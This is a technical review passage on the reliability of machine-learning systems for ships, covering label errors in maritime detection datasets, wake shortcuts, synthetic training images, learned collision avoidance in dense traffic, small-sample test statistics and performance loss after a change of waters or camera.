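People make mistakes when they label images by drawing thousands of rectangles around objects, particularly objects a few pixels wide. After a competition, Kiefer, Kristan and colleagues checked the second version of the SeaDronesSee dataset by hand (*1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023*, 2022). The training images had 404 objects without a rectangle and 257 misplaced rectangles, and the test images had 193 unlabelled objects and 240 misplaced rectangles. Many of the misplaced rectangles came from labelling software that follows an object from frame to frame and lags behind when the drone or camera moves quickly.

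Correcting the test labels raised the winning detector's mAP50 from 0.91 to 0.95, so label errors had caused almost half of its apparent shortfall from a perfect score. The ranking of the competitors hardly changed. Faulty labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between detectors but not for measuring error rates in a safety assessment.

Checking labels with a model catches only some of the errors. If the network overlooks the same distant buoy as the annotator, its prediction matches the faulty label and the check misses the error. *LaRS* reports running trained networks on all the images and inspecting large disagreements between predictions and labels, which exposed errors in 210 images. A later inspection of every movable obstacle by hand found and corrected about 3,600 more errors.

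Missing labels affect training because the training procedure treats every unlabelled area as background. If the detector reports an unlabelled boat, the procedure counts the report as an error and adjusts the network to make such reports less likely. Suppose annotators overlook 40% of boats of a certain small size, and nothing in the images distinguishes these boats from the other 60%. A detector that fits the labels perfectly would give every boat of that size a confidence of about 0.6, so with a cut-off of 0.7 it would report none of them.

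The same omissions can make the better of two detectors look worse. Suppose a test set shows 100 boats, but 20 small ones have no label. Detector A finds all 100, but the 20 unlabelled boats count as false alarms, so its precision is 80% and its recall 100%. Detector B finds only the 80 labelled boats and scores 100% on both. Deliberately leaving out small objects can have the same effect. *ABOships-PLUS*, a revised set of 9,880 images from a sightseeing boat, excludes very small objects from its labels. That may make the remaining labels more reliable, but a tester should ignore detections of the excluded objects instead of counting them as errors.

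Annotators can also disagree about what an object is. In the original *ABOShips* (2021), most discrepancies arose because annotators interpreted the class definitions differently, so the team clarified the definitions and had the images relabelled. Moosbauer (2019), in *A Benchmark for Deep Learning Based Object Detection in Maritime*, also found that SMD had inconsistent classes and few examples of some of them. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling everything "ship", because distant vessels are hard to classify and, in their view, a vessel's type is unimportant for avoiding a collision. However, a detector trained this way can't tell a fishing boat with nets from a tanker, which the collision regulations treat differently.

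### How a wake becomes a shortcut

Even correct labels can lead a model to learn the wrong cue. A rectangle labelled "ship" marks where the ship is, but not which pixels are evidence of it. A moving boat often leaves a bright wake much longer than its hull. If most boats in the training images have wakes, a detector can reduce its errors by relying on wakes. It may then miss a drifting boat, or report a boat where there is only a streak of foam.

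Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this shortcut in *Hull First, Wake Second*, using about 10,000 images, with more than 3,000 each from SMD, SeaDronesSee and a collection of ship images taken from above. They labelled each vessel's wake as clear, weak or absent, or ambiguous. They also outlined hulls, wakes, water that resembles a wake and other confusing water.

The table shows AP, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three existing networks and for HullWake, the paper's own detector. The worst-group score is the lowest AP among several groups of vessels. The last column shows the average fall in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the test weakens the evidence from the wake.

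| Detector | All vessels | Weak or no wake | Worst group | False alarms on wake-like water | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.6 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 118 | 0.226 |
| YOLO11-m | 57.3 | 45.5 | 44.1 | 109 | 0.207 |
| Mask2Former | 58.9 | 48.6 | 47.0 | 90 | 0.178 |
| HullWake | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 62 | 0.128 |

The difference between 54.6 and 43.2 for Faster R-CNN does not prove that the detector relied on wakes, because vessels without wakes may also be smaller or moored in front of a cluttered quay. The fall in confidence is better evidence because the test compares the same vessel with and without part of its wake. However, the test weakens features inside the network rather than editing the image, so it may also weaken some evidence from the hull.

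HullWake starts with Faster R-CNN, which proposes rectangles that might contain a vessel. The network computes one set of features from each rectangle and uses these hull features alone to decide the vessel's position. It then estimates which way the hull points. Since bow and stern can look alike, it samples 64 points in a corridor at each end, up to three times as long as the vessel, and combines them into wake features. The final decision uses

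combined features = hull features + α × wake features,

where the network computes α, between 0 and 1, for each proposal. The wake can therefore raise or lower the confidence but can't move the rectangle.

This structure alone does not remove the shortcut. When Wang and colleagues added wake features without further restrictions, AP on vessels with weak or no wake fell from 43.2 to 41.9, and false alarms rose from 118 to 137. The improvement came from extra terms in training:

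- The network must mark the wake where annotators outlined it.
- Its decision must change little when training weakens the wake features by up to half.
- For a real vessel, the score from the hull alone must exceed the score from the wake alone by a set margin. For water without a vessel, the score from the wake alone must be close to zero.
- Hull and wake features must not simply repeat each other.

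The first term, used alone, raised AP on vessels with weak or no wake to 50.6, about two-thirds of the full gain. It also takes the most labor, because somebody has to outline the wakes. Each of the other three terms, used alone, gave an AP between 48.4 and 49.7. Faster R-CNN was trained only with rectangles, so comparing it with HullWake partly measures the value of extra labels. Mask2Former is a fairer comparison because it also had outlines of vessels, and HullWake still beat it by 6.0 points on vessels with weak or no wake.

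The mixture of viewpoints limits what a ship operator can conclude from these results. From directly above, a wake 100 m long is five times the length of a 20 m boat. In an image from a camera 15 m above the water, the same wake is only about 2 pixels high if it runs from 1,000 m to 1,100 m away. The shortcut may therefore be weaker in images taken from a ship's bridge, or involve a different cue, such as the white water at the bow. HullWake's gain over Faster R-CNN was about as large on the SMD images (10.2 points for weak or no wake) as on the other images, which is encouraging, but most SMD videos were filmed from the shore.

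Wang and colleagues do not explain how they divided video frames between training and testing, and they used no outside test set, so leakage could have raised all the scores. They also report false alarms only as totals, which do not show how often a watchkeeper would get one. The study gives good evidence that wakes mislead detectors and that training can reduce the problem. An operator would still need to repeat the test on images from its own ships, including images of drifting boats and of empty water with breaking waves.

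### Collecting, reweighting and scoring the worst group

The most direct remedy for a gap is to collect the missing images. The LaRS team searched for online videos with phrases such as "night-time boat ride" and "boat ride in the rain", and selected more frames on which an existing network failed. They then trained one network, KNet, on two older datasets combined and, separately, on LaRS. On the LaRS test images, the first version had an F1 score of 60.6 out of 100 and the second had 73.4. Some of this gain probably comes from the similarity between the LaRS training and test images rather than from greater variety. Choosing frames on which a network fails also makes the benchmark harder than an ordinary voyage.

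Reweighting makes more use of the rare images a developer already has. With 980 daytime images and 20 night images, counting each night image 49 times gives both groups equal influence on training. But the network still trains on only 20 night scenes and may memorise them. Any wrong label among them also counts 49 times. Reweighting therefore works best when the rare group is small compared with the rest but still varied.

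Worst-group scoring does not change the model, but it prevents a good average from hiding a weak condition. If AP_g is the score for group g, the tester reports

worst-group AP = min AP_g

alongside the average. In WUTDet, the best detector had an AP of 71.8 overall and 65.5 in rain. The difference was much larger in the SeaDronesSee competition, where Kiefer and colleagues divided the camera angles into three equal ranges. The winner had an AP of 0.62 overall but 0.23 in the range closest to horizontal, and the Faster R-CNN baseline fell from 0.24 to 0.00. These views contained small objects near the horizon and made up fewer of the images. They are also the drone views most like those from a ship, so the average would be a poor guide for a shipowner.

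The choice of groups determines what this score can reveal. In the wake study, the worst-group score is lower than the score for vessels with weak or no wake, so the vessels must also be grouped in some other way, which Wang and colleagues do not specify. A tester who never labels wooden boats will not discover that they are the worst group. A very small group may have the lowest score by chance, so each group needs enough independent recordings, and their number should be published with the score.

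### Synthetic training images

Developers can also make images of conditions they rarely manage to film. The simplest method applies a physical formula, such as the earlier ones for haze, rain and snow, to a clear photograph. For darkness, Liu and colleagues also describe raising each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) to a power greater than one and adding random variation to imitate sensor noise. The original labels still apply because the ships have not moved. But if the artificial haze completely hides a distant ship, developers should remove its label so that the detector doesn't learn to report ships in blank haze.

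Simulating haze also requires the distance to the object shown at each pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Simulators avoid this problem because the software stores the position of every object. Feng and colleagues compare their simulated set with two earlier maritime haze datasets, neither of which records visibility. One has about 2,000 real images, but the clear and hazy ones do not show the same scenes. The other has 21,000 synthetic pairs and 500 real images.

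Another approach pastes real vessels into new backgrounds. Careless pasting can put a ship on land or make a distant one far too large. Mohammad and Younis therefore choose vessels whose angle and size suit the horizon's position and the amount of water in the picture. On average, their choices matched the original vessel on 2.4 of 4 geometric properties, compared with 2.0 for the best appearance-based method and 1.4 for random choice. In a blind comparison of the finished images, their method ranked first of six but was statistically tied with three others. More plausible images may produce better detectors, but these scores do not measure detection.

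Generative models, which learn to produce new images from examples, offer more variety, but their output depends on what those examples show. *Neptune-X* (2025) uses one to make training images for maritime detectors. Its dataset of 11,900 images includes 1,973 from LaRS and 400 from SMD, so it may have some of the same gaps. Generated images also need checking, because the generator in the earlier sea-state experiment sometimes damaged or erased the boats.

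Synthetic images have so far worked better as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. *SimuShips* (2022) provides 9,471 simulated images, and training a YOLOv5 detector on both real and simulated images raised its recall by 2.9%. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) reports that a detector trained on 5,000 synthetic examples per class and no real ones had precision and recall close to zero on real satellite radar images. The detector had apparently learned another kind of shortcut, relying on features that exist only in the synthetic images.

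Adding synthetic images can also stop helping while the training set still contains many real ones. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) tested different mixtures on tasks unrelated to ships. In a test on images of welds, accuracy peaked at 60 to 80 real images for every 100 synthetic ones. In other tests, adding synthetic images had inconsistent effects on one network and left another's accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. The best ratio for ships may be quite different, so a developer should increase the synthetic share in steps and stop when the score on real images no longer rises. For a fog detector, those images must show fog and come from recordings kept out of training. Developers who use synthetic images can therefore film less fog, but they still need real footage of it for the test.

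## Dense traffic and rare encounters in learned collision avoidance

Records of ship traffic have gaps much like those in the image datasets. Crews usually turn or slow down early enough to avoid danger, so their tracks give a model very few close calls to learn from. Dense traffic is also difficult because a manoeuvre that avoids one ship may take the vessel towards another.

### How predictors learn from recorded tracks

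To train a trajectory predictor, a developer cuts AIS tracks into short sequences. The network receives the first part of each sequence and forecasts the rest, and training adjusts the network to reduce the distance between forecast and actual positions. Nobody has to label the data, because each ship's later positions supply the right answer. *AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2026) notes that recent predictors rely mainly on AIS, and this convenience probably helps explain why.

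Early predictors used equations of motion. According to *NaviAIS* (2026), newer ones include networks that model how ships in crowded waters affect each other. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (Alam, Rodrigues-Jr and Spadon, 2025) points out that most predictors still forecast one ship at a time. A single-ship predictor cannot learn that a ship turned because another was approaching.

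Adding information about other ships does not guarantee better forecasts. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (Rastin, Donandt and Söffker, 2025) compared three networks on AIS tracks from an 18 km stretch of the Rhine. The only network that used surrounding traffic had the largest errors overall. The table shows the best network's average error when forecasting five minutes ahead.

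| What the ship did during the forecast | Test sequences | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Only met oncoming ships | 2,320 | 25 m |
| Overtook another ship | 149 | 43 m |
| Another ship overtook it | 109 | 65 m |

The average error, weighted by the number of sequences, is about 28 m, but the errors in overtaking are much larger. Nine in ten sequences involved only oncoming ships, and the training data probably had a similar mix.

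Rastin and colleagues also calculated how far ahead each network could forecast with an error reliably below 20 m. For the best network, the limit was 3.9 minutes when a ship met one oncoming vessel and 1.7 minutes when one vessel overtook it. These limits are somewhat generous because the calculation averages the errors at each moment before fitting a curve, which removes much of the variation between individual forecasts.

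### Why records contain few close calls

Rare behaviour is a bigger problem for safety than for average accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded crossings, the ship required to give way did so by turning in 995. A predictor that always forecasts a turn would be right 99.5% of the time, but wrong in the five cases where the other ship must act. If the other ship's avoidance system relies on this forecast, it may wait for a turn that does not happen.

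Collecting more records adds examples of rare encounters only slowly. If a ship fails to give way in one of every 200 crossings, a developer would need 200,000 crossings to get 1,000 examples. AIS records also leave out many small boats, and data cleaning may remove a sudden emergency turn because it looks like a position error.

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) likewise note that critical encounters are rare in maritime data. They therefore generated their training encounters in simulation, as developers of learned avoidance systems commonly do.

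### How avoidance policies learn in simulation

An avoidance policy is a program that chooses a course, speed or engine command from the current traffic picture. In reinforcement learning, the policy controls a simulated ship over many voyages and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher total reward than expected.

Many rewards use the closest point of approach (CPA), the point at which two ships will be nearest each other if both hold course and speed. The first section gave the formulas for the time to CPA and for the distance between the ships at that moment. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, trained a policy for a simulated boat 2 m long. Their reward adds 200 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 300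 for a collision. At each step it also subtracts

3 × ((4 − d)/4)² × (1 − t/24)

for every vessel with a CPA distance d below 4 m and a time t below 12 seconds. With 6 seconds left, the penalty is about 1.3 points for a predicted distance of 1 m but only 0.14 for 3 m. The policy therefore gets a warning well before any collision occurs.

CPA is sensitive to small errors in speed. In the first section's example, a fishing boat moving west at 2 knots passes about 180 m from the ship. If the tracker's speed estimate is off by half a knot, the predicted distance is about 450 m at 2.5 knots, or about 90 m at 1.5 knots, with the boat crossing behind the ship instead of ahead.

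In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that chooses among 18 headings. Before each choice, a geometric check removes headings that would lead to a collision within a few steps. The simulator varies the current from one voyage to the next, so that the policy does not depend on one exact set of conditions. The finished policy reached its goal in 93% of runs along a simulated coast and 90% in a port. A policy that learned the COLREGs through its reward reached its goal in 83% of runs along the coast and 77% in the port.

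These percentages appear to come from 30 runs each, so the difference on the coast is three runs. The "congested" waters contained three fixed obstacles and three moving ones. The moving ones followed set routes whatever the ship did, so a policy trained this way doesn't learn how other crews respond to its manoeuvres.

### What changes with several ships

Among n ships there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, or 10 pairs for five ships and 190 for twenty. Only 19 of those 190 pairs include the ship that carries the avoidance system. The other 171 still matter because two ships that avoid each other may turn into its path.

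The COLREGs define most duties for pairs of ships. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. An overtaking ship must keep clear of the ship it overtakes.

These duties can conflict. Suppose a ship has a faster ship coming up from behind and another crossing from the right. It should hold course and speed for the first but turn or slow down for the second. Müller and colleagues limited their experiments to two vessels for this reason. They argue that developers need a formal version of the rules that ships can always satisfy, and that proving ships can always satisfy it is difficult even with simplified ship motion. Until such rules exist, a test that counts every broken rule may penalise a ship for a violation it could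 not avoid.

Crowding also makes the traffic picture less reliable. A ship 200 m long, seen from the side at one nautical mile, hides a strip of water about 600 m wide at three miles. A boat may emerge from behind the ship, leaving little time to react. When two vessels pass close together, a tracker may also swap their identities and join the earlier part of one track to the later part of the other. A predictor that uses five minutes of past positions, like those tested on the Rhine, would then have a false turn in its input for up to five minutes.

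### Measured performance in dense traffic

Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with three to six other vessels and tested it with three to ten. Each run took place in a square 32 m wide. Scaled up to ships 100 m long, the densest test would put 11 ships in a square 1.6 km across, which is extremely crowded.

They combined the policy with a safety layer, a calculation that changes each command only as much as needed to keep the boat clear of nearby vessels. The required clearance grows with the uncertainty in those vessels' positions. Across all tests, the boat reached its goal in 83.6% of runs without a safety layer, 88.0% with an existing type and 93.6% with the new one.

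With ten vessels, the new layer's success rate was 82.0% and the existing layer's was 68.5%. Since each traffic level had 200 runs, the new layer's overall rate of 93.6% implies an average of about 95% with three to nine vessels, and the existing layer's overall rate implies about 91%. The new layer therefore failed nearly four times as often with ten vessels as it did on average with fewer, so its overall rate would be a poor guide to its performance in a busy harbour.

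The boat could reach its goal safely without following the COLREGs. Even with the new layer, it complied in only 52% of head-on and give-way crossing encounters. The test was strict, since a manoeuvre had to be early, substantial and on the correct side. But other crews rely on these manoeuvres to understand what a ship is doing, so failing to make them could create danger. The simulation does not show this danger because the simulated vessels held their courses whatever the boat did.

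Denser traffic similarly caused a learned policy in *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) to start avoiding other vessels earlier and deviate further from its planned path. The paper recommends safety margins that adapt to the traffic.

### How much sensor error avoidance can tolerate

In a separate experiment with three to six vessels, Zhang and colleagues gave the policy bad tracking data for 3 seconds of each run. They made the typical measurement error ten times larger and delayed the position data by 2 seconds. The tracking filter was still set for errors of the usual size, so its uncertainty estimates were far too low.

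A policy trained with a standard method reached its goal in 79.7% of runs, while policies trained with the new method did so in 91.4%. The new method gives less weight during training to moments when the filter's estimated uncertainty does not match its actual errors. This comparison does not show how many failures the bad data caused, because there were no matching runs on good data.

The results also varied between policies trained in the same way. Across five policies trained with the standard method, the success rate had a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the new method. A good result for one policy is therefore weak evidence about another trained the same way, and an assessor should test the exact policy that will go aboard.

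In *Robust decision making for the reactive collision avoidance of autonomous ships*, Lee et al. (2024) also found that training affects tolerance to noise. Their learned policy reached only 76% robustness when it had no information about the noise level during training.

Engineers can use such tests to decide how accurate the sensors must be. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ESREL safety conference, demonstrates the method. Most of the team work at DNV, a Norwegian organisation that sets technical standards for ships. They simulated one ship avoiding another, added random errors to the other ship's detected position, and ran each encounter 1,000 times at every noise level.

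In the crossing encounter, the average closest distance fell from 358 m without noise to about 330 m once the typical error reached 8 m. In the head-on encounter, it fell from 374 m to about 365 m, and only with errors above 15 m. Noise also led to more course changes of over 10°, which make a ship's intentions harder for others to read.

Suppose a designer requires an average distance of at least 350 m. The head-on results alone would allow errors of more than 15 m, but the crossing results require the error to stay below 8 m. The ship will meet both situations, so the 8 m limit has to apply. That limit is demanding, since a 1° error in radar bearing shifts a ship's measured position by 32 m at one nautical mile.

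Such a requirement would be safer if it limited how often the distance falls below a set minimum instead of relying on an average. The closest distances also became more variable as the noise increased, so some passes were much closer than the average.

The numbers apply only to the system that Løvoll and colleagues tested, a conventional planner that compares possible manoeuvres using a model of ship motion. A learned policy may respond to noise quite differently. The tests covered two encounters in calm, open water and used simple random errors instead of missed detections, swapped tracks or slow drift. The method is still useful because, unlike a detection score such as mAP50, it links sensor accuracy to passing distance.

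### How testers build encounters

Testing near-collisions with real ships is dangerous. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel reduce the danger by having a real vessel avoid simulated ones. Most tests, however, take place entirely in simulation, where the tester has to choose which encounters to include.

Testing on a fixed set of encounters makes it easy to compare two systems or two versions of one system. The encounters can be chosen by experts or taken from accidents, as the latter are in *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025). However, developers may tune a system until it passes the set without making it safer in other encounters.

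Sampling encounters from AIS records gives a realistic mix of traffic but brings back the shortage of close calls. If one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 55 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. Replayed ships also follow their recorded tracks even when the tested ship does something a real crew would have reacted to.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used reinforcement learning to search for encounters in which the system fails. The search steered two other ships towards the ship under test, with up to five turning points for each. Its reward favoured interception but penalised abrupt changes of direction, to keep their tracks plausible. It caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations, and in between 64 and 69 when the team repeated the training.

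This result does not mean the system would collide in two-thirds of real encounters, because real crews do not try to hit other ships. The tested system was also simplified and had a known weakness in that it dealt with threats one at a time. The search is useful for the collisions it records, which engineers can replay to find the cause. A search that finds no collisions may mean that the system is safe or that the search was poor.

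To estimate risk from test failures, a tester also needs to know how common each type of encounter is. If a type makes up one in 1,000 encounters and the system fails in 4% of realistic tests of that type, that type contributes one failure per 25,000 encounters of all types (0.001 × 0.04).

Developers can also train on the encounters that a search finds. Müller and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with three versions that repeatedly searched for encounters in which the policy broke the rules and added those encounters to the training. The other vessel always had to follow the rules, so any violation came from the policy.

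| Result | Ordinary training | Training with searches |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Random encounters: no rule broken | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random encounters: followed the rule when one applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Searched encounters: followed the rule when one applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

Every policy looks excellent in the second row because no rule applied in most runs. A buyer should therefore ask for compliance figures from only the encounters where the ship had a duty to act.

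The gain on random encounters is convincing, but the last row probably exaggerates the benefit. Its encounters came from the training pools of the search-trained policies, which is a form of the leakage described earlier for images. Those policies also reached their goals much less often, partly because they made larger avoiding turns, so the reward would need further adjustment to make them useful. Training included no ships that break the rules, so a policy that does well here may still fail when another ship does not give way.

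### The MARIN tests and what 55 encounters can prove

In 2026, the British company Robosys Automation tested its VOYAGER AI navigation software in simulation at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. According to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software*, the tests used 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more other ships. MARIN also ran the software in dense traffic taken from AIS data, among fishing vessels, near the shore, and in encounters generated at random or designed by experts.

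MARIN produced scores for safety, predictability and compliance with the COLREGs, but the company's announcement gives none of them. It also omits how many scenarios the software passed, the closest distances, whether the software received perfect positions or positions with realistic sensor errors, and which parts of the software, if any, are learned. The headline uses "validates", but the text describes a testbed that will be able to validate such systems only "once mature".

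The announcement calls the evaluation independent, but it also says the two organisations' relationship dates to 2018. According to Maritime Journal's *RoboSys' Voyager AI goes live at world-renown MARIN*, MARIN tried an earlier Robosys product in its ship simulator for a project that ended with North Sea trials in 2019. In 2020 the two announced a further collaboration on testing autonomous navigation, with that product as the benchmark. This does not make the results wrong, but a testbed developed with one company's product as its reference may suit that product better than a competitor's. Publishing the scores and the scoring method would therefore make the result much more useful.

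Even a perfect score would prove less than it seems to. Suppose a system fails in a share p of all encounters, and a tester draws n encounters independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 55, the limit is 5.3%. A system that fails in one encounter out of 20 would have about a 6% chance of passing all 55. If the system failed once in the 55 encounters, the limit would rise to about 8%. It takes about 3,000 random encounters without a failure to show with the same confidence that a system fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000.

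The 55 DNV scenarios do not support even the 5.3% limit, because they were chosen rather than sampled at random from traffic, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower. A chosen set can show that a system handles each listed type of encounter at least once, whereas a small random sample might miss some types altogether. The randomly generated encounters at MARIN could support a limit if the testers published how many they ran, how they drew them and how many the software failed. That limit would apply only to the simulated traffic and sensor errors and to the version tested, so the testers would have to restart the count if the developer retrained the model.

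## Changes of waters, ships and operating patterns after training

A model can do well on its test set and still fail on another coast, even if every sensor works perfectly. Developers usually take training and test images from the same collection, so the test covers only the waters, cameras and months in that collection. In the first section's notation, the test estimates the error under p_train, but a ship's safety depends on the error under p_use.

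### How a new camera position, season or ship matters

Changing a camera's height changes how a boat's vertical position in the image relates to its distance and apparent size. From a camera 15 m above the water, the waterline of a boat 500 m away is 1.72° below the horizontal, or about 50 pixels in a 1,920-pixel image that covers 60°. A boat 20 m long, seen from the side, is about 66 pixels wide at that distance. If the operator mounts the same camera 30 m above the water on a larger ship, a waterline 50 pixels below the horizontal is 1,000 m away, and the same boat is only 33 pixels wide. A detector that has learned the usual size of boats at each vertical position may reject this one as too small. A network that has learned to estimate distance from vertical position would place it at half its true distance.

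Even when a ship's route stays the same, the light changes with the seasons. At 60° north, the noon sun is about 53° above the horizon in midsummer but less than 7° in midwinter. A south-facing camera then points almost straight at the sun and its reflection. A detector trained on summer images may have had very few examples of this kind of glare.

A manoeuvring policy also depends on the ship it steers. Cui and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then used them on a real 17-ton vessel with two water jets without further training. The vessel oscillated rapidly along its path when steered by a policy trained without varied simulated conditions. The researchers say that varied conditions teach the policy to keep correcting for forces it has not modelled. They compared tracks from open-water trials, which illustrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs.

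### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Liang and colleagues trained eight detectors on each of three datasets and tested them all on Ship-GEN, a mixed set of 3,276 images. The training sets were their own WUTDet, from the waters near Zhoushan, and two older ones, WSODD and WaterScenes. The table shows average precision (AP, from 0 to 100) for the detector that did best on WUTDet.

| Ships | Trained and tested on WUTDet | Trained on WUTDet, tested on Ship-GEN | Trained on WSODD, tested on Ship-GEN | Trained on WaterScenes, tested on Ship-GEN |
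|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 25.4 |
| Small | 56.7 | 44.6 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Medium | 73.1 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| Large | 88.4 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 |

The detector trained on WUTDet lost about 25 points, and the other seven lost between 20 and 26. The loss in truly unfamiliar waters is probably larger, because Ship-GEN includes part of WUTDet's own test set. If that part made up a third of the images and AP behaved like a simple average, the score on the rest would be

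(46.3 − 71.8/3)/(2/3) ≈ 34.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training on WUTDet helps detectors generalise. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because Ship-GEN combines test images from WUTDet and the other two datasets, so every detector was tested partly on images from the dataset it was trained on. Training on WUTDet gave much better scores for small ships, but training on WSODD gave slightly better scores for large ones. WUTDet has the highest share of small ships, so many of the small ships in Ship-GEN may come from it. Separate scores for each source would show how well each detector handles images from the datasets it was not trained on.

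Differences in labelling can also lower a score. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that cross-dataset results combine the effects of unfamiliar scenes and different category lists. Liang and colleagues avoided the category mismatch by keeping only vessels and labelling them all "ship", though annotators may still have drawn the bounding boxes differently.

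An older experiment separated training and test images more cleanly. In *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Žust and Kristan (2022) tested a network trained on images from a small uncrewed boat. Its F1 score, out of 100, was 93.5 on other images from a small uncrewed boat but 75.8 on SMD, the Singapore dataset filmed mostly from the shore. On SMD its precision was 87.3% and its recall 67.0%, so most of its detections were correct but it missed about a third of the obstacles.

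A change of viewpoint can also make detections less precise. Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan (2025), in *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification*, tested two detectors on drone images from Abu Dhabi, one trained only on images taken from boats and the other also trained on aerial images.

| Test sequence and measure | Boat-level images only | With aerial images |
|---|---|---|
| A, mAP50 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
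| A, average over overlaps of 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.517 | 0.773 |
| B, mAP50 | 0.946 | 0.992 |
| B, average over overlaps of 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.558 | 0.817 |

The first detector found most of the boats but drew its rectangles less accurately. This matters when software calculates a boat's position from the rectangle. On this drone, moving the centre of a rectangle by one pixel shifted the estimated position by tens of metres. Viewpoint may explain only part of the gap, because the second detector also had nearly four times as many training images, and they included photographs of the competition's target boat, some of them taken in Abu Dhabi.

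The loss can be smaller when the viewpoint stays the same. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) tested models trained on satellite images of the Lower Mississippi on other inland waterways. Performance typically fell by 2% to 5%, but barge counts at the test location were much less reliable. Their symmetric percentage error was 80%, equivalent to counting seven barges when there were three.

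### How traffic and machinery models age

A traffic predictor learns where ships went under past conditions. After attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea began in late 2023, many shipping lines sent their vessels around the Cape of Good Hope. A predictor trained on earlier tracks would have learned routes that many ships had since abandoned, and its training data would have included much less traffic off South Africa than there was after the rerouting.

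Suppose all ships used to turn 30° at a certain buoy, but after a change to the channel 5% of them continue straight on. At 12 knots, a ship covers one nautical mile in five minutes. A predictor that still expects the turn is then wrong by

2 × 1 × sin 15° ≈ 0.52 nautical miles, or about 960 m.

If its average error for the other ships is 28 m, as it was for the best network on the Rhine, the overall average rises to about 75 m. The median barely changes, so an operator who watches only the median would miss the problem.

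A machinery model becomes less accurate over time because the readings of a healthy ship change. In another invented example, a model has learned that a ship with a clean hull burns 30 tonnes of fuel a day at 14 knots. It raises an alarm when consumption is more than 8% above its prediction. Weed and barnacles on the hull add 1% a month to consumption, so after about eight months the alarm sounds even though the engine is healthy.

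Suppose the engineers then retrain the model on recent data, and it predicts 32.4 tonnes. Divers later clean the hull, which should bring consumption back to 30 tonnes. If an engine fault now adds 7%, the ship burns 32.1 tonnes. This is still less than the model predicts, so no alarm sounds.

A change of fuel abruptly shifts the baseline for fuel consumption. Heavy fuel oil contains about 40.2 megajoules per kilogram and marine gas oil about 42.7, so a ship that switches to gas oil needs about 6% less fuel by mass for the same energy. Methanol contains only about 19.9, so the ship would need about twice as much of it as of heavy fuel oil. A model that predicts energy instead of mass avoids this shift without retraining, although exhaust temperatures may still change.

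These examples show how ageing works but not how fast it happens on real ships. The cross-dataset tests above do not measure that speed, because they change the place or the camera as well as the date. *Protocol before progress* took its ship tracks from a single month, so its results cannot show how a predictor performs a year later. To measure ageing, a developer would have to freeze a model and score it on data from each following month, with separate scores for new routes. For machinery, the developer should also separate the scores at every hull cleaning, overhaul and change of fuel.

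### Fine-tuning on local data

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on a small set of labelled local examples. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), which summarises good practice from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes a common version. The developer keeps the network's earlier layers, which extract features, and replaces the final layers with new ones trained on the local images. Those images should come from the ship's operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

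*MMUSV-Sim* (2026) measured how many labels this takes. It took a YOLOv8 detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on different shares of two maritime training sets. The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.5, then AP averaged over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Share of training images | SeaShips | SMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.4 / 46.6 | 95.9 / 70.7 |
| 5% | 95.7 / 64.6 | 98.4 / 84.1 |
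| 10% | 96.9 / 70.9 | 99.0 / 88.1 |
| 100% | 99.3 / 85.2 | 99.4 / 95.3 |

The detector needs only a few labels to learn to find most ships, but many more to draw accurate rectangles around them. These figures probably make fine-tuning look easier than it would be aboard a ship, because SeaShips has almost no distant ships and SMD consists of near-identical video frames. If SMD was split into training and test sets by frame instead of by video, even 1% of the frames would include four or five from an average video, and the detector would have seen most of the test scenes in training.

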